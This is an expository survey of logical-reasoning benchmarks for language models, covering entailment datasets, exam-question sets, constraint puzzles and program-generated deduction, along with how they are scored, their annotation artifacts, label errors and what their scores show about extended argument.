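# Logical-reasoning benchmarks for language models: what puzzles, entailment tests and synthetic deduction show about arguing at length

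## What a logical-reasoning benchmark is and how it is scored

A logical-reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of short problems used to measure how well a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) draws conclusions from stated information. Each problem, or item, comes with a correct answer, and the model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

Getting machines to reason from explicit statements is one of the oldest aims of artificial intelligence. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trace it to the Logic Theorist of 1956 and the Advice Taker of 1959. For decades the obstacle was having to translate knowledge into a formal notation before a program could reason over it. Language models accept problems in ordinary sentences, so they are easy to test on logic, and researchers have created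 many such tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability*, count 18 reasoning benchmarks of all kinds for 2020 and 435 for 2025.

People often treat a high score on such a test as proof that a model reasons well in general. To judge whether they are right, we need a few terms from logic.

### Valid and sound arguments

An argument here is a set of claims in which some serve as reasons for another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* calls the reasons premises and the claim they support the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument is sound if its premises are in fact true.

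An argument can be valid without being sound. The same encyclopedia's entry on *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because the premises are false.

An argument can also be invalid when every sentence in it is true, and this case is easier to miss. The course notes *Philosophy 112* give an example: some ducks are birds, and no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The same pattern would let us argue that some swimming animals are fish, and no fish are mammals, so no swimming animals are mammals. Both of those premises are true, but the conclusion is false because whales are mammals that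 swim.

Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains after replacing the particular nouns with letters. "All A are B; no B are C; so no A are C" is valid whether A stands for tigers or toasters. Benchmark builders rely heavily on this because it lets a program insert arbitrary names into a valid form and record the right answer without any information about the things named.

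### Logical and textual entailment

Premises logically entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. Many tests called reasoning tests use a looser relation, textual entailment, also called natural language inference. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines one passage as entailing a second, H, when a typical human reader of the first "would infer that H is most likely true".

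Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set up the first of these challenges and describe it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) of PASCAL, a research network. One of their pairs shows how textual entailment differs from logical entailment. The text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal and six other people. The hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers labelled the pair True while conceding that it is not certain, since the cardinal could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. The text therefore entails the hypothesis textually but not logically, and a system that required certainty would be marked wrong on this pair despite applying the stricter logical standard.

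Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, complained that the challenge mixed several kinds of inference. "Bill murdered John" entails that Bill killed John because of what the words mean. "Some soldiers were killed" merely suggests that others survived, and the speaker can take it back by adding that perhaps all of them are dead. Other pairs require knowledge of the world, and the three researchers thought a few labels were simply mistakes. For example, the organisers had labelled the claim that hippos attack humans True, based on a sentence about hippos often coming into conflict with people.

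A test of logical entailment measures whether a model keeps strictly to what the premises guarantee, while a test of textual entailment measures whether it reads as people do, including by filling gaps with common knowledge.

### Three families of item

One family of benchmarks contains entailment pairs and exam questions that people write or collect. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a pair from recruitment tests, which is shortened here. Ten new television shows started in September: five sitcoms, three hour-long dramas and two news magazines. By January seven were still running, five of them sitcoms. Does it follow that at least one of the cancelled shows was a drama?

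Exam questions are usually multiple-choice, and some concern the quality of an argument. In another example from Liu and colleagues, investigators stop people in the street and find twenty Geminis willing to appear on television and take a personality test. They discover that all twenty are unusually sociable and conclude that birth signs influence personality. The candidate has to pick which of four statements identifies the worst flaw in the method.

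In program-generated deduction, software writes the facts, the rules and the question. A shortened item in the style of Clark and colleagues reads: "Bob is big and round. Dave is green and rough. Big people are rough. Anyone who is both young and round is kind. Rough people are green. True or false: Bob is green?"

A constraint puzzle has one assignment that satisfies every clue, and the task is to find it. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built a thousand of these for *ZebraLogic*, modelled on the old riddle about which house holds the zebra. Their small example is roughly as follows. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1 to 3, counting from the left. Each has a different drink (milk, tea or water) and a different hobby (cooking, gardening or photography). Arnold is not in house 1, and neither is the photographer. Eric drinks milk and does not live in house 2. Arnold drinks water. The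 cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker. The solver must work out each person's house, drink and hobby.

### Where the correct answers come from

For entailment pairs, the stored answer is a human judgement. In the 2005 PASCAL challenge, one annotator wrote and labelled each pair, and a second judged it without seeing the original context. They agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed about another 13% as potentially controversial, so the test excluded about a third of the original material. The remaining pairs are less ambiguous than ordinary text, where readers can disagree about what follows. For exam questions, the stored answer comes from the examiners' key.

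In the other two families, a program works out the answer. Clark and colleagues use software that generates a small set of facts and rules in formal logic, applies the rules until nothing new follows, chooses statements to ask about, and then turns everything into English with templates. The labels are exact only under what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which counts anything the software cannot prove as false. In the item above, Bob is never described as young, so the stored answer for "Bob is kind" is False, though an ordinary reader might say there is no way to know. Some other benchmarks add a third answer, Unknown, for such cases.

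Lin and colleagues build each puzzle from its solution. They fill in a random grid, list the clues that are true of it, and delete clues one at a time. Each time, a solver (a conventional program for formally stated problems) checks that the puzzle still has only one solution.

Marking is automatic in all these tests. The prompt sets an answer format, and a script extracts the model's answer and compares it with the stored one. Most scripts check only the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this answer-level scoring and distinguish it from step-level scoring, which also marks the intermediate reasoning. Under answer-level scoring, a model whose reasoning is as bad as the duck argument still gets full marks if its conclusion happens to be right.

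### Chance levels and partial credit

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would earn. If the correct answers are evenly spread, chance is 50% for items with two options, 33.3% for three and 25% for four. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 33.63% for the model LLaMA-13B on FOLIO, a set of logic problems whose possible answers are true, false and unknown. That score is close to chance for three options, but it would be well below chance on a two-option test.

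One way to put different formats on a common footing is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide by the room that is left above chance:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correction for guessing, a raw score of 70% becomes 40% on a two-way test, 55% on a three-way test and 60% on a four-way test. The guessing baseline is higher when the answers are unevenly spread. A model that always answers True scores 70% on a test where 70% of the stored answers are True.

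Scores also vary by chance. The 2005 entailment test had 800 pairs, half of them True. The standard deviation of the score from random guessing on such a test is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 800, or about 1.8 percentage points, and twice that is about 3.5. The PASCAL organisers therefore set the threshold for beating chance at 53.5%, using the usual 5% significance level. Several systems entered that year did not reach it.

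An answer to a puzzle can also be partly right. Suppose a model's only mistake in the three-house puzzle is to swap two people's hobbies. It has seven of the nine cells right, so it scores 78% under cell-level scoring but zero under puzzle-level scoring, where only a perfect grid counts. Assigning the names, drinks and hobbies at random would, on average, get a third of the cells right but complete the whole grid only once in 216 tries (each of the three attributes has 6 possible orders, and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216).

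The gap between cell accuracy and puzzle accuracy can widen quickly as grids get larger. A model that got each cell right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 36-cell grid about 16% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, though. *Logic.py* (2025) describes a system in which a language model passes the puzzle to a constraint solver. The system solved 91.4% of whole ZebraLogic puzzles and got 92.98% of cells right, so the puzzles it failed added very few correct cells.

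Lin and colleagues treat the puzzle-level score as the main figure, which seems right for a test of deduction. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a completed grid with even one wrong cell must break a clue or a background rule.

### Chains of thought, reasoning models and saturation

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Researchers first obtained it by prompting, either telling the model to work step by step or showing it worked examples, and found that it substantially raised scores on complex problems.

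A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought by default, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues tested models on the ZebraLogic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 81.0%, taking the best of three runs, while the best model without such training, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 36.2%. An old score for "language models" may therefore be very weak evidence of how well reasoning models perform.

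A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their own models up to August 2025. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and tests of commonsense and logical reasoning were among the kinds that most often reached that score. This is a loose threshold for saturation, since a test can still rank models at 80%. But developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it, and outsiders generally cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much from test items in the training data.

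### From short items to extended arguments

An extended argument is a text that supports a contestable conclusion through many linked steps, with unstated premises and competing considerations. Examples include a court judgment and a long essay in favour of a tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) mentions a prosecutor's closing speech, which gathers the evidence and concludes that the defendant's guilt explains it best. The defendant may still be innocent, even if the speech is excellent. According to the encyclopedia, it is increasingly common to hold that everyday argument mostly does not follow the canons of deduction, although some philosophers maintain that deductive argument is widespread well beyond specialist circles.

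A high score on short items with one checkable answer can be evidence, but not proof, that a model can follow, judge and write an extended argument. A model could solve every zebra puzzle and still lose track of the argument in a ten-page legal brief. The strength of the evidence depends on whether success on the items draws on much the same abilities as extended argument does.

Benchmark builders differ in how much they claim their tests show. Lin and colleagues write that their puzzles "embody core skills relevant to real-world applications", such as planning, scheduling and resource allocation. Clark and colleagues leave open whether their model is really reasoning, and claim only that it reliably reproduces a formal reasoner's input-output behavior. Deveci and Ataman suspect that gains are often specific to one benchmark, because scores frequently fall again on a new, harder test of the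 same kind of reasoning.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the further premise. Test scores show how a model's performance changes as items grow deeper or larger. Rewording experiments change an item's language but keep its logic, which can show whether a model relied on the wording. In training experiments, researchers give a model practice on logic problems and look for improvement elsewhere. Correlations across many models show whether those that do well on logic items also do well on other tasks. This is evidence about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Researchers can also compare the items with real arguments to see what the items leave out, such as unstated premises and defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion even though every earlier premise was true. Finally, they can give models whole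 arguments to assess or write. This is the most direct test but the hardest to mark, because there is seldom a single correct answer to check against.

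## Entailment datasets and exam questions written by people

People wrote the items in the first family of tests, either for the benchmark itself or for an exam. These items read more naturally than ones generated from templates, but a model can score well on them by learning the writers' habits, without drawing the inference. Much of the research on these datasets is about how often this happens.

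### Entailment pairs

FraCaS is a set of 346 problems, similar to textbook exercises, that a European research project produced in the mid-1990s. Each problem depends on a particular feature of language, such as quantifiers, plurals or comparatives, and the usual answers are yes, no and don't know.

The PASCAL challenges replaced exercises with ordinary text, but each challenge had fewer than a thousand examples. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) judged this too few to train a neural network. They trained three simple programs on the third challenge, which got between 61.5% and 63.6% of its pairs right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

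Their own dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing", one worker wrote the entailed hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport." Tying both sentences to one scene made it clear that they described the same event, which had been uncertain in earlier datasets. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The best model in the original paper scored 78.2%.

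Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same method for MultiNLI. They took the premises for its 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, including phone calls, travel guides and the official report on the 9/11 attacks. A model that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored about 72% on MultiNLI. Individual human annotators chose the majority label 89.0% of the time on SNLI and 88.7% on MultiNLI.

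By 2019 models had caught up with those figures. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a model called RoBERTa that reached 92.6% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI. They doubted that it understood language as well as this suggested, so they paid people to fool it. A writer received a passage and a target label, then wrote hypotheses until the model mislabelled one or the attempts ran out. Other people checked the label. The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new pairs after each. In one example, the passage contrasted melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons, and the model accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat.

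The resulting test set, ANLI, has 3,200 pairs, each of which fooled the model used in its round. Low scores are therefore partly a result of how the pairs were selected, and the first round's model scores exactly zero on that round. Even a RoBERTa model trained on data from all three rounds scored only 53.7% overall and 44.4% on the third round, compared with 33.3% by chance.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six later models from the Llama and Mistral families. The best reached 80–90% on some entailment sets but no more than 70% on ANLI's third round. All six were trained only to predict text, so the result is a poor guide to today's reasoning models. Developers now rarely report entailment scores. Among the major releases the paper surveyed, only GPT-3's included any.

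### Exam questions and FOLIO

Professional examiners have already tuned the difficulty of exam questions for people. ReClor takes its questions from the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and LogiQA takes its questions from China's civil-service examination. Questions in both datasets have a short passage and four options, like the question about sociable Geminis in the previous section. AR-LSAT uses a different part of the LSAT, the "logic games", in which candidates work out, for example, who can speak on which day under a list of rules. Each question has five options and is close to a constraint puzzle in prose.

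ReClor's test set has 1,000 questions and the test set for LogiQA's second version has 1,470, according to *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own tests, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 57.3% on ReClor and 51.9% on LogiQA. Chance is 25% on both.

FOLIO is a dataset written by people in which each item has a short story, a conclusion and a label of true, false or unknown. Every sentence also has a translation into first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some things. For example, "All dogs bark" becomes ∀x (Dog(x) → Bark(x)), or "for any x, if x is a dog, then x barks". A solver can therefore derive the label from the formulas and compare it with the stored one. The dataset has roughly 1,360 training items and 275 each for validation and testing. LLaMA-13B, as noted earlier, scored near chance on it. *HyperLogic* (Zhang,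 Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on 200 FOLIO examples, and they scored between 84.5% and 86.0%.

### Guessing the label from half the item

The labels in an entailment dataset should depend on the premise. A partial-input test checks this by hiding the premise and having a model predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words as features. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that weren't, against a baseline of about 35%.

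The clues came from the shortcuts that crowd workers took. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral pairs, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption left open. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the examples in the instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as a true alternative and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one.

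No single word revealed most of the labels. "Sleeping", one of the strongest clues, appeared in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Length was also a clue. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, the model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows four of the ten datasets and the third round of ANLI.

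| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Strong model with both sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.5% | 55.5% | 80.6% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% | Poliak and colleagues |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | Nie and colleagues |

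On SPR, a model given only the hypotheses outperformed the best published system that also used the premises. SPR's hypotheses concern people's roles in events, as in "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and a reader can guess that a judge would be aware of a dismissal. Poliak and colleagues consider such background knowledge a more legitimate basis for an answer than accidents of wording, though neither requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise. On ANLI's third round, including the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

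A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains clues, but a model trained on whole pairs may not use them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items that their classifier had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. The clues, or something that goes with them, probably raised its score, but it also used much more than the clues, since 72.7% is far above chance.

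*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a different check, which deleted the premises only at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, all trained on complete MultiNLI pairs, fell to about 35% accuracy, roughly what always choosing the most common label would score. An older kind of network still scored 45%. This is some evidence that the newer models relied less on the hypothesis alone, but it isn't conclusive, because a missing premise is unlike anything in their training. A model that uses clues in the hypothesis on normal pairs might still fall back on a single label when half of the input disappears.

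### HANS and the structure of sentences

Some shortcuts involve both sentences, so hiding the premise can't expose them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned three unreliable rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor."
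- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of words within it. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept."

Each rule usually works on MultiNLI. The training set has 2,158 entailed pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 261 such pairs with another label. McCoy and colleagues therefore generated a test, HANS, on which the rules fail half the time. It has 30,000 pairs, 10,000 for each rule, and each pair is labelled either entailment or non-entailment.

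BERT, then one of the best models available, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it and three other models were nearly always right when the answer was entailment, but in most cases scored below 10% when the answer was non-entailment, where chance was 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, while linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so they probably weren't following the same rules as the models.

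The training data was largely at fault. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's roughly 393,000, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT also improved on a separate set of comparisons with different vocabulary. But the added pairs only partly fixed the problem. In one run, they left out passive sentences labeled entailment but kept those labeled non-entailment, and BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had replaced one crude rule with another.

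### Choosing an argument's unstated premise

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task comes closer to extended argument than any of the entailment sets. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated premise that connects the reason to the claim. Suppose the claim is that a town should close its library on Sundays, and the reason is that few people visit then. One candidate is that a library is worth opening only when many people use it. The other is that it is worth opening even when few do. Only the first makes the reason support the claim, while the second supports the opposite claim.

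Early models did badly. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that a model that scores text by how probable its word sequences are was "basically random on the test set", and takes this as a sign that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

BERT reached 77% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which involves choosing the correct warrant for an argument. This was three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised by the score and found that statistical cues in the dataset accounted for all of it. The strongest cue was the word "not", which appeared more often in correct warrants than in incorrect ones.

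They then built a version without this weakness. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If the claim is that the town should *not* close its library on Sundays, the right warrant is that a library is worth opening even when few people use it. Every word in the warrants now occurs equally often in right and wrong answers, so cues in the warrants no longer help, and all the models they tested fell to chance accuracy.

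BERT dates from 2018, and its failure has little direct bearing on current models. But it is a serious warning about method, because BERT scored almost as well as people on a test of real arguments, and that score turned out to be no evidence that the model understood the arguments.

### Answering exam questions without logic

Exam questions allow another shortcut, because a candidate can often use general knowledge to rule out implausible options. Chung and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its score rose on both exam sets, from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA's second version.

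These gains are small. With 1,000 questions, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain on ReClor could be noise. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be sure the model obeyed the instruction not to use logic. The safer conclusion is that the instruction did not visibly lower scores. That still raises doubt about whether these tests measure logical reasoning, at least in models of GPT-3.5's generation.

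In a second, more damaging check, Chung and colleagues moved the four options through every position and counted a question as correct only if GPT-3.5 got it right each time. Its score on LogiQA dropped from 51.9% to 15.9%, so many of its right answers had depended on the order of the options.

Their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, makes knowledge of the world useless. A program combines formulas such as "A implies B" and uses a solver to work out what follows. It then replaces the letters with unrelated sentences from SNLI and MultiNLI, which produces premises like "if a man is playing a guitar, then the children are asleep". On the test set of 900 four-option questions, the instruction to avoid logic lowered GPT-3.5's score from 32.2% to 28.6%, again a small change, but in the expected direction.

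Four computer science graduate students who had passed a screening test in symbolic logic averaged 86.7% on 60 of the questions. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 51.3% on a small subset. The three models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 77.5% and 80.5%, so most of the gap to the students has closed. Scores on these questions are better evidence of deduction than ReClor scores, because plausibility can't help a model choose the answer. But the questions are less like ordinary argument, where judging a reason depends partly on knowing the subject.

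### Disputed and mistaken labels

In both SNLI and MultiNLI, five people labelled each of the pairs chosen for checking, and all five agreed on only about 58% of them. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The dataset's official label is neutral, so a model that answers entailment or contradiction is marked wrong.

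Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that such splits between annotators often persisted when they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. Many of the splits are therefore not due to carelessness, but arise because the pair has no single right answer. A later dataset, ChaosNLI, records 100 extra judgements for each of more than 4,500 items so that researchers can compare a model's answers with the whole spread of opinion.

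Madaan and colleagues used it to examine 40 MultiNLI items that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had supposedly got wrong. All 40 left some room for interpretation. In one case 31 of the 100 annotators chose the model's answer, and in another a majority did, even though MultiNLI's stored label was different. Once models score around 90% on these datasets, further gains may largely come from better guessing which reading most annotators prefer.

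FOLIO also contains errors, although its labels are supposed to follow from formulas and so should be more reliable. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 entries from the validation set by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of them. Some of these formulas had mismatched brackets or other notation errors, but most were well formed and misstated the English. In another check, 18% of the stored labels differed from those a solver derived from the original formulas.

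Incorrect formulas matter most to researchers who test translation from English into logic. With the corrected formulas, three models' translation scores rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The scores of 84.5–86.0% for 2026 models instead measure whether a model picks the right label, and fewer labels than formulas were wrong. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 labels, which they give as 8.4% of the dataset. If that rate holds for the examples in the 2026 test, a perfect reasoner would score about 92%, and label errors could account for around half of the models' apparent errors.

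### What newer tests repaired

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, introduced LogiEval to test a wider range of reasoning than the older exam sets. It has 6,235 questions in ten formats from exams in English and Chinese, including the LSAT, the GMAT and China's civil-service examination. Seven reasoning models from 2025 scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall. On argument analysis, the format closest to ReClor, they scored between 81.2% and 89.9%, and six of the seven beat the human figure of 85.2%. They scored lower on syllogisms, between 51.9% and 73.5%.

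The variety is an improvement, since similar total scores conceal quite different strengths. But LogiEval still depends on the examiners' answer keys, and its questions come from public practice material that models may have seen in training. A harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, consists of questions that a smaller model got wrong. Models average 37.97% on it, which the LogiEval paper attributes to "fundamental reasoning bottlenecks". That may be partly right, but selecting questions this way also picks up any with ambiguous wording or a wrong key, and strong models would all fail those too.

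HyperLogic, a Chinese benchmark, checks its labels by deriving each answer twice. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems about everyday, institutional and fictional situations. AI agents then made the problems harder, without working out the answers. Two agents built on different companies' models separately translated each finished problem into formal rules, and solvers computed the answers. A human expert reviewed the translations with the help of automated checks, and the team released only problems for which both corrected translations gave the same answer. Many questions require a count or a complete list of possibilities, so lucky guesses are much less likely than with four options.

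The main set has 195 problems with 922 sub-questions, and a problem counts as solved only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. Seven models from 2026 scored between 44.6% and 77.6%. A second set of 100 problems is much harder. No model exceeded 16% when answering directly, and the best reached 57.0% when it could write and run code.

LLMEval published an earlier release of the project as LLMEval-Logic, which also keeps about 20% of its items private to guard against leaks into training data. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only 37.5% of the hard problems, although it answered 76.0% of their sub-questions correctly.

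HyperLogic's text is also far longer than an SNLI caption, with the background to a problem in the main set averaging about 3,300 Chinese characters. Between 50% and 64% of each model's mistakes came from missing possibilities that the rules allowed or adding ones that they excluded, while 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule. Success on HyperLogic may not carry over to long arguments, because the difficulty lies mostly in keeping track of a large set of cases, which a reader of a legal brief or a political essay seldom has to do.

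## Deduction problems generated by program

Generating test items by program avoids the crowd workers' habits that can give answers away. The program can also calculate every label instead of relying on people's judgement, and it can produce any number of items at a chosen deduction depth, which is the number of successive rule applications needed to reach the answer. However, random sampling turned out to leave other clues to the answers.

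### How a generator works

The program that generates RuleTaker, a dataset by Clark and colleagues, works in logical notation until the last step. It first draws up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random. Some problems only give people attributes, as in "Alan is blue", while others also relate animals to one another, as in "The cat chases the dog".

The generator then applies the rules until nothing new follows. This procedure, called forward chaining, also produces a proof of each conclusion. At each depth, the generator makes one question from a proved statement, with the answer True, and one from the negation of another, with the answer False. It adds an equal number of questions about statements it could not prove, and negates half of those to keep True and False balanced. Templates turn the formulas into English, and the generator then stores each question with its answer and depth.

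A problem from Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, shows the procedure at work. In shortened form, its facts are that Erin is young, Charlie is big, Charlie is blue and Dave is white. It has four rules:

1. If someone is blue then they are kind.
2. Kind people are young.
3. If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
4. If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

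The question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is blue, so rule 1 makes Charlie kind. Kind people are young, so rule 2 makes Charlie young. Charlie is both big and young, so rule 3 makes Charlie quiet. The answer is True, with a proof of depth 3.

### Closed and open worlds

Whether Erin is quiet depends on how the program treats missing information. Nothing in the problem shows that Erin is kind. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats anything it cannot prove as false, so Erin is not kind. Rule 4 then makes Erin big, and rule 3 makes Erin quiet. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the program can neither prove nor disprove is Unknown. Erin might be kind, so rule 4 does not apply and the answer is Unknown.

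| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown |
| Dave is quiet | False | Unknown |
| Dave is not quiet | True | Unknown |

RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, and ProofWriter has both closed-world and open-world versions. The choice affects the reasoning as well as the labels, because in a closed world a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. If we add the fact that Erin is blue, Erin becomes kind, rule 4 no longer applies, and "Erin is quiet" changes from True to False. This is a simple case of defeasible reasoning. But the reader of a real argument has to judge which missing facts can safely be ignored, while here a single assumption settles this for every problem.

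### Early scores, and what other generators added

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RuleTaker problems up to depth 3, and it got 97.6% of depth-5 questions right. When they deleted a sentence that the proof needed, its answer should have changed from True to False, but it did so only 81% of the time. When crowd workers put the rules into their own words, the best model not trained on such paraphrases scored 66.6%, while a model trained on them scored 98.8%.

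Six months before RuleTaker, *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) used generated stories about families, without stating the rules of kinship. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and then phones his brother, Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The model is asked how Brett and Jim are related. To answer "grandfather", it needs to know that brothers share a father and that a father's father is a grandfather. The program builds a random family tree, picks a relation to ask about, and works backwards to a set of facts that imply it. It then assembles the story from short passages written by crowd workers.

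CLUTRR leaves its rules unstated, which brings it a little closer to ordinary argument, where much also goes unsaid. But the rules are few and fixed, and nobody would dispute them. Crowd workers with limited time got only 40–50% right when a story needed more than three facts, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) introduces a new system for CLUTRR and ranks this system below frontier reasoning models. It also identifies nine stories in which the benchmark's rules lead to two different relations, so even calculated labels can be faulty.

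ProofWriter's main addition was to have the model write the proof as well as the answer. One model, trained on closed-world problems up to depth 3, got 72.9% of answers right at depth 5 but only 27.4% of proofs. A proof counted as right only if it exactly matched a stored one. Tafjord and colleagues did much better with a model that wrote one proof step at a time, adding each conclusion to the facts before writing the next. It got 98.9% of answers and 87.8% of proofs right at the same depth.

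A language model can also use its knowledge of the world as a shortcut. If a problem asks whether Fae the cat is a carnivore, the model can answer without reading the rules. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, therefore built PrOntoQA, which can replace real categories with invented ones such as "wumpus". Every proof in it uses only one rule, modus ponens, as in "all cats are carnivores, Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore".

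*LogicBench* (2024) covers more kinds of inference but only one step at a time. Each item tests one of 25 named patterns, though *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) counts only 19 as distinct because six appear in two versions. Multi-LogiEval combines named rules over several steps.

LogicBench tests 25 patterns of inference, including modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P). GPT-4 scored 59% on modus tollens items in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") whose correct answer was yes. Three graduate students answered a small sample covering all 25 patterns and averaged 84% on the sample's propositional items whose correct answer was yes.

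The wording may explain some of GPT-4's errors. LogicBench used GPT-3.5 to turn its templates into short stories. In one, Liam knows that he will order pizza if he finishes work early, but "on this particular day, he decided against ordering pizza". The expected conclusion is that Liam didn't finish early. A sensible reader might instead suppose that he finished early and changed his mind. The template's plain statement that he won't order pizza leaves less room for this reading.

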